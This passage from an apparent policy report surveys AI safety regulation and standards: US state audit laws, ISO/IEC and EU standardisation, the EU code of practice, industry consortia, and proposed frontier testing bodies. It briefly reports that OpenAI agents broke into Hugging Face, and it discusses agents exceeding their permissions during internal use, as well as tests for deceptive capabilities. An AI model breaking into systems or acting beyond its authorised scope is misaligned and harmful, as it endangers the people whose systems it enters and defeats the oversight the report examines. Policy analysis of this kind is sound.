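The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum for a later violation is $3 million, less than 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer the audit rule covers. If a required step cost $10 million, a developer would save money by skipping it and paying one such penalty, but it could face several penalties and bad publicity. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and private citizens can't sue under the Act.

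Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the Act's requirements, provided the federal rule requires equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports. A purely private standard could not replace the Act's requirements.

#### California

An early, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have rewarded developers for getting their models certified by an approved private body, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version dropped this presumption and proposed a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

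The final law has neither. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set out how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organisation. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers some reason to get an audit, though much less than the early version did, and leaves victims a better chance in court.

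A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But free access to a company's models can also make a verifier dependent on it. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* describes an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, into how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI gave METR free access to its models, of which METR used about $400,000 worth. This access supported the work and didn't enrich METR, but a verifier that can't afford an investigation without such help needs the developer's goodwill. The agency will have to decide whether its conflict-of-interest rules cover this.

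From 2029, California's AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to review their own work or to assign staff who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids this only while the person is working on the audit, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job there the day after finishing.

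AB 1405 also gives weight to private standards by requiring registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" that suit the system they are auditing, to the extent such standards exist. Illinois similarly refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. AB 1405 names particular documents for licensed accountants, who can meet its independence and reporting rules partly by following their professional institute's code of conduct and attestation standards. Otherwise, neither law specifies which industry standards count or requires the bodies that write them to be open or balanced. If a consortium's audit method became common enough, it could therefore acquire legal weight in California without an official approving the text. Until somebody writes a suitable standard, auditors will have to rely largely on their own methods.

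## What ISO, IEC and the European bodies have written for AI

California's auditors will have to follow recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. The formal bodies have worked on AI standards since 2018, but most of what they have finished covers vocabulary, data and management rather than tests of what a model can do.

### The joint committee on AI

ISO and the IEC write AI standards in SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. JTC 1 proposed SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017 and chose an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. The subcommittee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) reports that at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, it added societal concerns to its programme in response to comments from ISO's management board.

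The American national body runs the secretariat, and Diab's term lasts until the end of 2027, according to ISO. A Chinese convenor leads the working group on computational methods. The more than 250 participants at the April 2026 meeting in Singapore included experts from the United States and China, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

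The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members and 6 published documents. By September 2025 the committee had 49 participating members, 26 observers and 40 published documents, with another 61 in progress. iTeh Standards' catalogue *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* listed 45 published standards in April 2026.

These totals include technical reports that contain no requirements, such as a 2025 report on the benefits of AI systems. The standards that measure something mostly deal with ordinary performance. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, list one for the accuracy of systems that sort data into categories and another for how well neural networks withstand misleading inputs. In its plan, the working group on computational methods put a "potential AGI related topic" at least five years away. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,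 usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.)

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. SC 42 set up a group to study the idea in October 2019 and approved the project a year later, and the standard was published in December 2023. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025), the drafters aligned ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for information security.

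To get a certificate, an organisation decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its leaders issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI systems against them and decides how to deal with the risks it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from and planning how to tell users about incidents. The organisation must justify in writing each control it includes or leaves out.

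The organization must also assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, including people who never bought the product. It then monitors its own performance, carries out internal audits, reports the results to senior managers and corrects any failures.

Private certifiers, not ISO or the IEC, audit organisations and issue the certificates, which usually last three years with a shorter audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for these certifiers, including specialist knowledge of AI. The organisation still chooses and pays its certifier, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial there.

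Several AI companies hold certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified it. Microsoft has one that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot. A certificate covers only the activities it names, so a buyer has to check whether it applies to the whole company or one product.

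None of these certificates shows that a model is safe. Suppose two developers have identical models that give some help to a novice planning a cyber attack. One releases its model because its criteria treat that help as acceptable, while the other withholds its model because its criteria don't. Both can meet ISO/IEC 42001 if they followed their own procedures and kept the records, because the standard contains no test for dangerous capabilities and sets no limit on them.

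Certifying the process may still be useful, because developers release new models every few months and a rule about who must approve a release doesn't go out of date as quickly as a test. Clear responsibilities may also prevent a team from releasing an untested model by mistake. But as with ISO 14001, the companies that apply for certification may already be the better-run ones.

Two related documents give guidance rather than requirements, so an auditor can't certify a company against them. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to carry out an impact assessment, including for foreseeable uses the developer may not have intended.

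### Europe's missed deadlines

In the European Union, two private bodies, CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, write most harmonised standards. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. The European Commission asked the two bodies for AI standards in May 2023, and they accepted, according to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. The standards were for "high-risk" systems, which the EU's AI Act defines largely by use, for example in hiring, education, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Most of the standards therefore deal with harms outside this report's narrow sense of AI safety.

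JTC 21 missed its first deadline, April 2025, and the Commission revised its request in June 2025. A presentation published by the Council of the EU gives the new deadline as August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives it as August 2025, but that would have left only two months. JTC 21 also missed the August 2026 date.

By October 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published one of the standards, EN 18286, and the rest were still in development. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its entry into force to 14 October. EN 18286 describes how providers of high-risk systems should set up the quality management system the Act requires, with procedures for design, testing, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Like ISO/IEC 42001,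 it mainly concerns how a company runs itself.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, publishing a standard doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission still has to review each standard against the Act.

#### Why the work ran late

The original schedule was short. The Commission allowed 23 months for a whole set of standards, while SC 42 spent more than three years on ISO/IEC 42001 alone. The drafters also started before legislators had settled the Act. Its final text appeared in July 2024, nine months before the first deadline.

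JTC 21 couldn't adopt the ISO/IEC texts unchanged either. ISO's general guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still neglect risks to people.

Other projects competed for the experts' time. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the technical board of CEN and CENELEC decided in September 2025 to postpone any new proposal not directly linked to the Commission's request. Two weeks later it asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish key drafts. It also allowed a standard to skip the final vote if it was approved in the public enquiry, the round in which national members vote and anyone can comment.

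CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if a draft skips the formal approval vote, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. Objectors to Office Open XML at least had their comments considered before the final result. The law firm CMS reports that critics thought the smaller groups and shortened steps weakened the principle of consensus, and that some of the drafters expected serious harm to standardisation. EN 18286 seems to have gone through the formal vote anyway, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one that closed on 11 June 2026.

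Outsiders had already complained that the committee was hard to follow. One group questioned the Commission about transparency and the range of experts in JTC 21, then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC set up a task group on inclusiveness, but in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, still asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Wider participation could further delay the remaining standards, but without it the people the Act protects have little say in what counts as compliance.

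#### The Omnibus

Because of the delay, a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to start applying in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the postponement would ensure that standards and guidelines were ready first. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* also mentions lobbying by large American and European technology companies, so missing standards may not have been the only reason. Companies have still seen that a late standard can postpone a legal duty, which gives those that dislike the duty less reason to help the committee finish. The new dates are fixed,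 so this problem is smaller unless companies expect another extension.

### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, far too soon for a committee to write standards for them. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Act provides for a code of practice that developers can use to demonstrate compliance until standards exist.

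The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. They took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, and published the final code in July 2025, about ten months after the first meeting. The experts could settle a disagreement by choosing the wording themselves, like the neutral participant in Farrell and Simcoe's model, whereas JTC 21 has to find consensus. Campaign groups complained that developers had better access to the experts than they did.

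More than 20 companies signed the code at the start, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of these models must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The first three largely match the narrow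 sense of AI safety used in this report.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the measures. A developer writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk and explains which it will accept. The developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and reviews it at least every 12 months. For each model, the developer identifies ways serious harm could happen, runs evaluations that are at least state of the art, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the model.

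The code also requires developers to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to report serious incidents. Deadlines for the first report range from 2 days, for major disruption to critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other harms.

Following the code is voluntary and doesn't create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. But the underlying duties are compulsory, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $3 million for a repeated violation in Illinois.

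### What the formal standards leave out

A safety standard for frontier models would have to cover at least five things. The table compares the formal standards with the code, which is not a formal standard.

| Needed | Formal standards | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | None in force; ISO/IEC 42119-8 proposed for general testing methods | Yes, but the developer chooses the tests |
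| Thresholds for holding a model back | None; ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation set its own risk criteria | Partly; the developer must set and justify its own |
| Security of model weights | Partly, through general security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 | Yes |
| Incident reports | Partly; EN 18286 for high-risk systems, and an SC 42 project in progress | Yes, with deadlines |
| Limits on internal use | None | Partly, through risk assessment before release |

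Singapore put forward ISO/IEC 42119-8 in April 2026. Its agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG describe it as the first international standard for testing generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It would cover benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Common methods would make it easier to compare two laboratories' results but would not determine which result is bad enough to stop a release. If work on the text began that month, ISO's usual three-year limit would let it continue until 2029 before the approval stage.

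The security standards have a similar gap. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 shows that a company manages the security of its information, but the company decides how much protection its model weights need. Protection that keeps out ordinary criminals may not stop a foreign intelligence service, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Incident reporting should be easier to standardise, because it doesn't depend on predicting what a model might do. Agarwal and Nene found that most jurisdictions did not legally require AI incidents to be reported and had no standard way to classify them. SC 42 has since started a project on the subject. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), fewer than 30% of the 24 countries assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

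Internal use is the least covered. A developer may give a new model access to its own code and computers months before any customer sees it, and an agent that exceeds its permissions can do damage in that time. The code calls for developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Act's duties depend on placing a model on the EU market, and purely internal use generally doesn't count as doing so, so a developer could avoid those duties by keeping its most capable model in-house.

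## What AI companies' consortia have written and planned

The largest AI developers have started to write some of the missing rules themselves. They can move faster than JTC 21, and they know more about frontier models than almost anyone outside. But they would have to follow these rules, which gives them a reason to keep the rules lenient.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Appia Foundation | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
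|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Founded in 2023 | Launched in June 2026 | Planned, with no confirmed launch |
| Members | Large AI developers | 13 companies at launch, including developers, manufacturers and a card company | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it |
| Output | Technical reports and private warnings between members | Specifications for assessing AI systems | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
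| Power over members | An agreement to share information | None announced, though customers could demand evidence | Undecided |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It admits only companies that develop frontier models, so it does not try to balance producers with users.

The Forum publishes reports on methods. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers how to test whether a model could help with a serious attack, and *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) discusses how a developer might decide that a risk is too high. These reports give developers a common vocabulary, which any later standard would need. They don't set a threshold that every member must apply or require members to change their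 practices.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

Members have a good reason to warn each other about flaws, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. A company that reports a flaw may later benefit from a rival's report. Dangerous capabilities are more awkward to report, because a company that tells its rivals its new model can break into networks also reveals how far its research has got. The exchanges are private, so outsiders can't tell whether members report dangerous capabilities as readily as flaws.

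### Appia and evidence that passes down the chain

Appia instead deals with how a company that buys an AI system can check what it is getting. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 17 June 2026 within its Joint Development Foundation, which gives standards projects a ready-made legal structure. Appia is meant to turn general standards, such as those from ISO and the IEC, into criteria that an assessor can check.

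Its specifications have two layers. As the names suggest, the "Requirements and Guidance" layer covers the requirements a system should meet, and the "Assessment Enablement" layer covers how to check that it does. Both consist of modules, and a company needs only those that fit its role, its component and the laws that apply to it. When a supplier shows that it meets a module, its customers can reuse the evidence.

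Suppose 200 software firms build products on the same model. Assessing the model costs $100,000, and assessing what each firm has added costs $20,000. If every firm has to assess both, they spend $24 million in total. If the developer has the model assessed once and shares the evidence with the firms, the total falls to $4.1 million.

However, a mistake in the shared assessment reaches all 200 firms. If one assessment misses a serious fault 5% of the time, two independent ones would both miss it only 0.25% of the time. The evidence can also go out of date if a customer retrains the model or connects it to tools that the assessor never saw, so each piece of evidence has to state which version of the model it covers and how the assessor set it up.

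The 13 initial members included the AI developers OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI. They included no universities or campaign groups. Mastercard and the chip designer Arm joined, as did five equipment makers: Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric and Ericsson. The other three members have businesses that would benefit from more assessment. Nemko tests and certifies products, Naaia sells compliance software, and Armilla AI works on insurance for AI.

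Appia has announced no penalty for members that ignore its specifications. Any pressure to follow them would have to come from buyers such as Siemens, which could write a module into their contracts, or from insurers. Armilla's chief executive argues that shared criteria make AI systems easier to insure. The Underwriters Laboratories mark became hard to do without because insurers and inspectors asked for it.

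Appia's director, Craig Shank, introduced it by talking about decisions on loans, schools and jobs, which fall outside the narrow sense of AI safety. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary hopes Appia will also turn "emerging frontier AI practices" into open specifications. Customers probably won't push very hard for that. A bank wants to know whether a model will mishandle its loans, but has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger attack a hospital.

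When Appia launched, it had a white paper and a plan for its specifications, but had not finished any of them. Once a specification is finished, Appia can submit it to ISO and the IEC by the same fast route that OpenChain and SPDX used.

### Hassabis's proposal for a supervised body

Neither body can stop a member from releasing a dangerous model. By July 2026 the American government had intervened twice without settled rules. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at first, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Developers had commercial as well as safety reasons to want a testing system, since a known test with a time limit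 is easier to plan around than a sudden order.

On 14 July Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was "probably only a few short years away". He stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

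Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator, with industry funding and federal oversight. As Axios describes it, the body would use regularly updated benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. If the tests found major risks, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

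Making review compulsory matters more than the number of days. Suppose a model would earn $12 billion a year in the United States. A 30-day delay would then cost its developer at most about $1 billion. While review is voluntary, a developer in a close race could save that money by skipping it, and would lose only the "prestige" that Hassabis expects testing to bring. Once review is compulsory, a developer that skipped it would risk the whole $12 billion, and couldn't hide a public release. But a review that begins 30 days before release would miss whatever the model had been doing inside the company for months.

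Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because testing needs expensive staff and computing power. Industry funding need not make the tests unreliable. In the Gujarat trial, a central fund paid the auditors, and false reports fell sharply. A pooled fund for AI could work similarly if companies had to pay into it and couldn't choose their testers, but a voluntary body would always know that a large funder might leave.

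The plan won support from several of Google's competitors. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Block's Jack Dorsey and Box's Aaron Levie among those who endorsed it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent".

The companies agreed on testing but disagreed about who should have the final say. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block releases. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify companies and countries, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

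Amodei's version leaves out the voluntary period, the weakest part of Hassabis's plan, and would depend less on the companies' money. But someone would have to create the agency and staff it with people who can test frontier models, and developers can usually pay those people more. Hassabis hoped to have his body running before the end of 2026.

### How the plan lost its supervisor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on Hassabis's idea. By 24 September the plan had changed, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they meant to go ahead without government oversight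 and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李, summarizing The Information's report in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before it would get further involved.

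李 lists four jobs for the Authority:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- approving independent audit firms and auditors

The third of these could be more useful than it sounds, because a promise to test a model "thoroughly" can't be audited until someone specifies which tests to run and on which version of the model.

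The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. Some wanted to add tests to CAISI's, but the group had not settled how to divide the work. In June, Trump also ordered a framework for voluntary model reviews. Semafor reported that a White House official said the framework was finished on schedule by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the text. Without the text, a developer that hadn't been briefed would have had trouble deciding whether to take part.

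The Authority's membership and the definition of a frontier model were also undecided. The group had discussed possible leaders, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. Some of the people being considered had not yet been asked.

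Most of this comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Stan notes that The Next Web did not verify it independently. OpenAI has confirmed the talks but not these details. One news aggregator has since reported a launch, but the report was still unconfirmed in early December 2026.

The companies have not said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules. A developer expelled from the Authority could keep selling its models, whereas a brokerage expelled from FINRA has to close.

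California's law on AI auditors might give the Authority some influence anyway, if the Authority's audit rules became the recognised industry standard. Developers would still make their own release decisions.

### The cartel charge and the antitrust waiver

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as accepting that AI needs guardrails but disputing "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

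A safety rule can favour large companies without mentioning them. If a review costs $5 million per model, one review would take 0.0125% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $40 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process would need.

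The developers reply that they want to regulate only the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe. Hassabis also proposed an independent majority on the board as a safeguard. Both replies were weaker in September than in July, because by then three competitors were planning the body themselves and had not settled who else could join. Charging small firms lower fees, as the W3C does, would deal with part of the problem, but resolving Gomez's question about who writes the rules would require giving those firms a role in writing them.

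Cohere accepts some joint commitments. In November, Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards.

The antitrust problem becomes harder when companies want to slow down together. Amodei has sought an antitrust waiver to allow this. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, as in the game with two developers, so each has a reason to wait for the others. But an agreement among competitors to hold back products is also what a cartel would want. It could let them spend less on research while customers waited longer for better models. The text of the agreement might look the same whether its purpose was safety or profit.

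The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce antitrust law, has been suspicious. The existing protection for joint ventures wouldn't stop the government from suing over an agreed delay, and such a delay is much harder to defend than a shared test.

Congress could write a narrow waiver that covered only pauses after a specified test result, for a limited time and with a public agency's approval. That would reduce some of the suspicion, though the agency would need to understand the test well enough to refuse approval. The federal agency Amodei proposed would avoid much of the difficulty, because a company that delays a model on a regulator's orders hasn't made an agreement with its competitors. That agency doesn't exist yet, which is the main reason the waiver matters.

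### Meta's refusal and open-weight models

Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Meta's position is that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Meta's position has some merit. If every developer uses the same tests, they may all miss the same danger, while companies working separately might catch different ones. But a common minimum wouldn't stop a company from running extra tests. Meta's position also doesn't address harm to outsiders, since a company that takes full responsibility for its own losses may still do too little to prevent a cyber attack on somebody else.

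Meta does cooperate to some extent, as a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's reports leave release decisions to each member, whereas the body Hassabis proposed would eventually have taken some of those decisions away from companies.

Developers of open-weight models have a separate worry, that a safety test could be harder for their models to pass. Anyone can download these models, run them privately and remove their safeguards. Hassabis would apply the same rules to open and closed models from any country, but the test must specify whether a model's safeguards are on or off. Testing with safeguards on would miss what people can do with an open-weight model after removing them. With safeguards off, a closed model might fail even though its developer can watch for misuse and block it. Testing each model in the form that an attacker could actually use would be more accurate, but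 would make it harder for open-weight models to pass.

The stakes are also higher for an open-weight release, because nobody can recall the copies. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities and be beyond any government's control. He added that the major laboratories' future models would bring risks too. An American market rule could keep a foreign developer from selling a service in the United States, but would do little to stop an attacker from downloading the developer's weights elsewhere.

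According to 李, the Authority does not expect to cover Meta or many open-source developers in its first round, though it could do so later if their models reach its threshold. This spares them the early costs, but their competitors could meanwhile write the rules they would later have to meet, which some people in the industry fear. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical still, and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body to respond to public concern, whether or not it solves the problem.

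### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while the Authority was still a plan, a wider group of companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitment is voluntary and also covers oversight by company boards.

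Meta and Nvidia signed the accord even though their chief executives had opposed new regulation. The accord relies on each company to check itself, so it fits Zuckerberg's position better than a common standards body would.

The signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December to set dates, with SpaceX attending as the owner of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives them as follows:

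| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

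The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment in critical areas and make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is very close to the second half of this report's definition of AI safety, which concerns systems that act outside their authorised scope. The controls could also cover models that developers use only internally, where the EU's rules and Hassabis's review are weakest.

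An auditor hired by the company and a committee of the company's own board are responsible for verification. The schedule announced in December includes no check by a government agency, although the task force can ask about progress at further meetings. Gujarat's factories also hired their own auditors before the trial there, but they at least had a regulator that could shut them down.

Directors will have to decide how closely to question the auditor. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) recommend more active oversight in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. They write for EY, an audit firm that stands to gain if boards buy more help with oversight.

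The auditors are due to start a month before the minimum standards are in place, so at first they may have little to measure a company against. The Authority could solve this if it launched early in 2027 and wrote one set of standards for everyone. Otherwise, each of the six companies may write its own minimum standards, and auditors could report that all six fully comply even though the standards differ.

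## What a single global standard for AI safety could mean

Illinois, California and the EU have different rules for frontier developers, and the companies in the White House accord may add six more sets. A single global standard would replace all these rules, but people use "single global standard" to mean four different things. Governments could agree on any one of them and still disagree about the rest.

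### One text, one level, one certificate or one authority

| Meaning | What would be the same everywhere | An existing case without the other three |
|---|---|---|
| One text | The document that developers and testers work from | ISO/IEC 23894, which gives advice on AI risk but sets no limit, and which nobody can certify a company against |
| One required level of safety | The amount of risk that keeps a model off the market | France, Germany and Italy have the same general drink-driving limit, each in its own law |
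| One certificate | The proof that a model has passed, so that no country has to test it again | Many countries let visitors drive on foreign licences, although driving tests differ |
| One authority | The body with the final say over a release | The UN Security Council decides case by case what threatens international peace, without a published test |

The distinction matters in negotiations because a government that would never let a foreign body overrule it might still be willing to use a common test. Another government might sign a common text because it doesn't set a required level of safety.

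### The plug that few countries adopted

In 1986 the IEC published IEC 60906-1, a standard design for a household plug and socket that any country with mains electricity of around 230 volts could use. South Africa adopted it and Brazil uses a modified version, but most countries kept the plugs they had, so the single standard made almost no difference.

By then, hundreds of millions of homes already had other sockets. A country that switched would have had to live with two systems for decades, and its travellers would have gained little until other countries switched too. Anyone who needed an adapter could buy one for a few dollars, so the failure to agree did little harm.

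Countries can tolerate differences in how their AI rules are written much more easily than differences in the level of safety they require. If Australia and the EU want incident reports in different formats, a developer's staff can convert one into the other. But they can't convert a lenient test into a strict one. If one country accepts a model that helps people break into networks, its neighbours may be attacked even if they banned the model.

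### How aviation does it

The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency. Its council adopts minimum standards for matters such as the airworthiness of aircraft and the licensing of pilots. Each state puts these standards into its own law, and a state that departs from one is supposed to notify ICAO. The state that registers an aircraft certifies it, and other states must accept the certificate if the requirements for issuing it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

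ICAO audits how well states oversee their airlines, but it can't ground an aircraft, so other states have to act when oversight is weak. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until the FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. The restriction applied to every Mexican airline, including well-run ones, so they all had a reason to press their government for better oversight.

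In aviation, a single text sets minimum standards, which states may exceed, and states accept each other's certificates conditionally. There is no single authority, and each state controls access to its own airspace.

This arrangement works partly because an aircraft has to land, so a country can protect the people underneath by turning away unsafe aircraft. Turning away an unsafe AI model protects a country's own consumers from bad service, but an attacker can still use the model from abroad. ICAO's standards also draw on decades of accident investigations, but frontier AI has nothing comparable yet.

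### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) adapts the aviation model by proposing an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions. The organisation would check whether a country's rules and enforcement meet a minimum standard for overseeing AI developers, and that country's regulator would deal with the companies.

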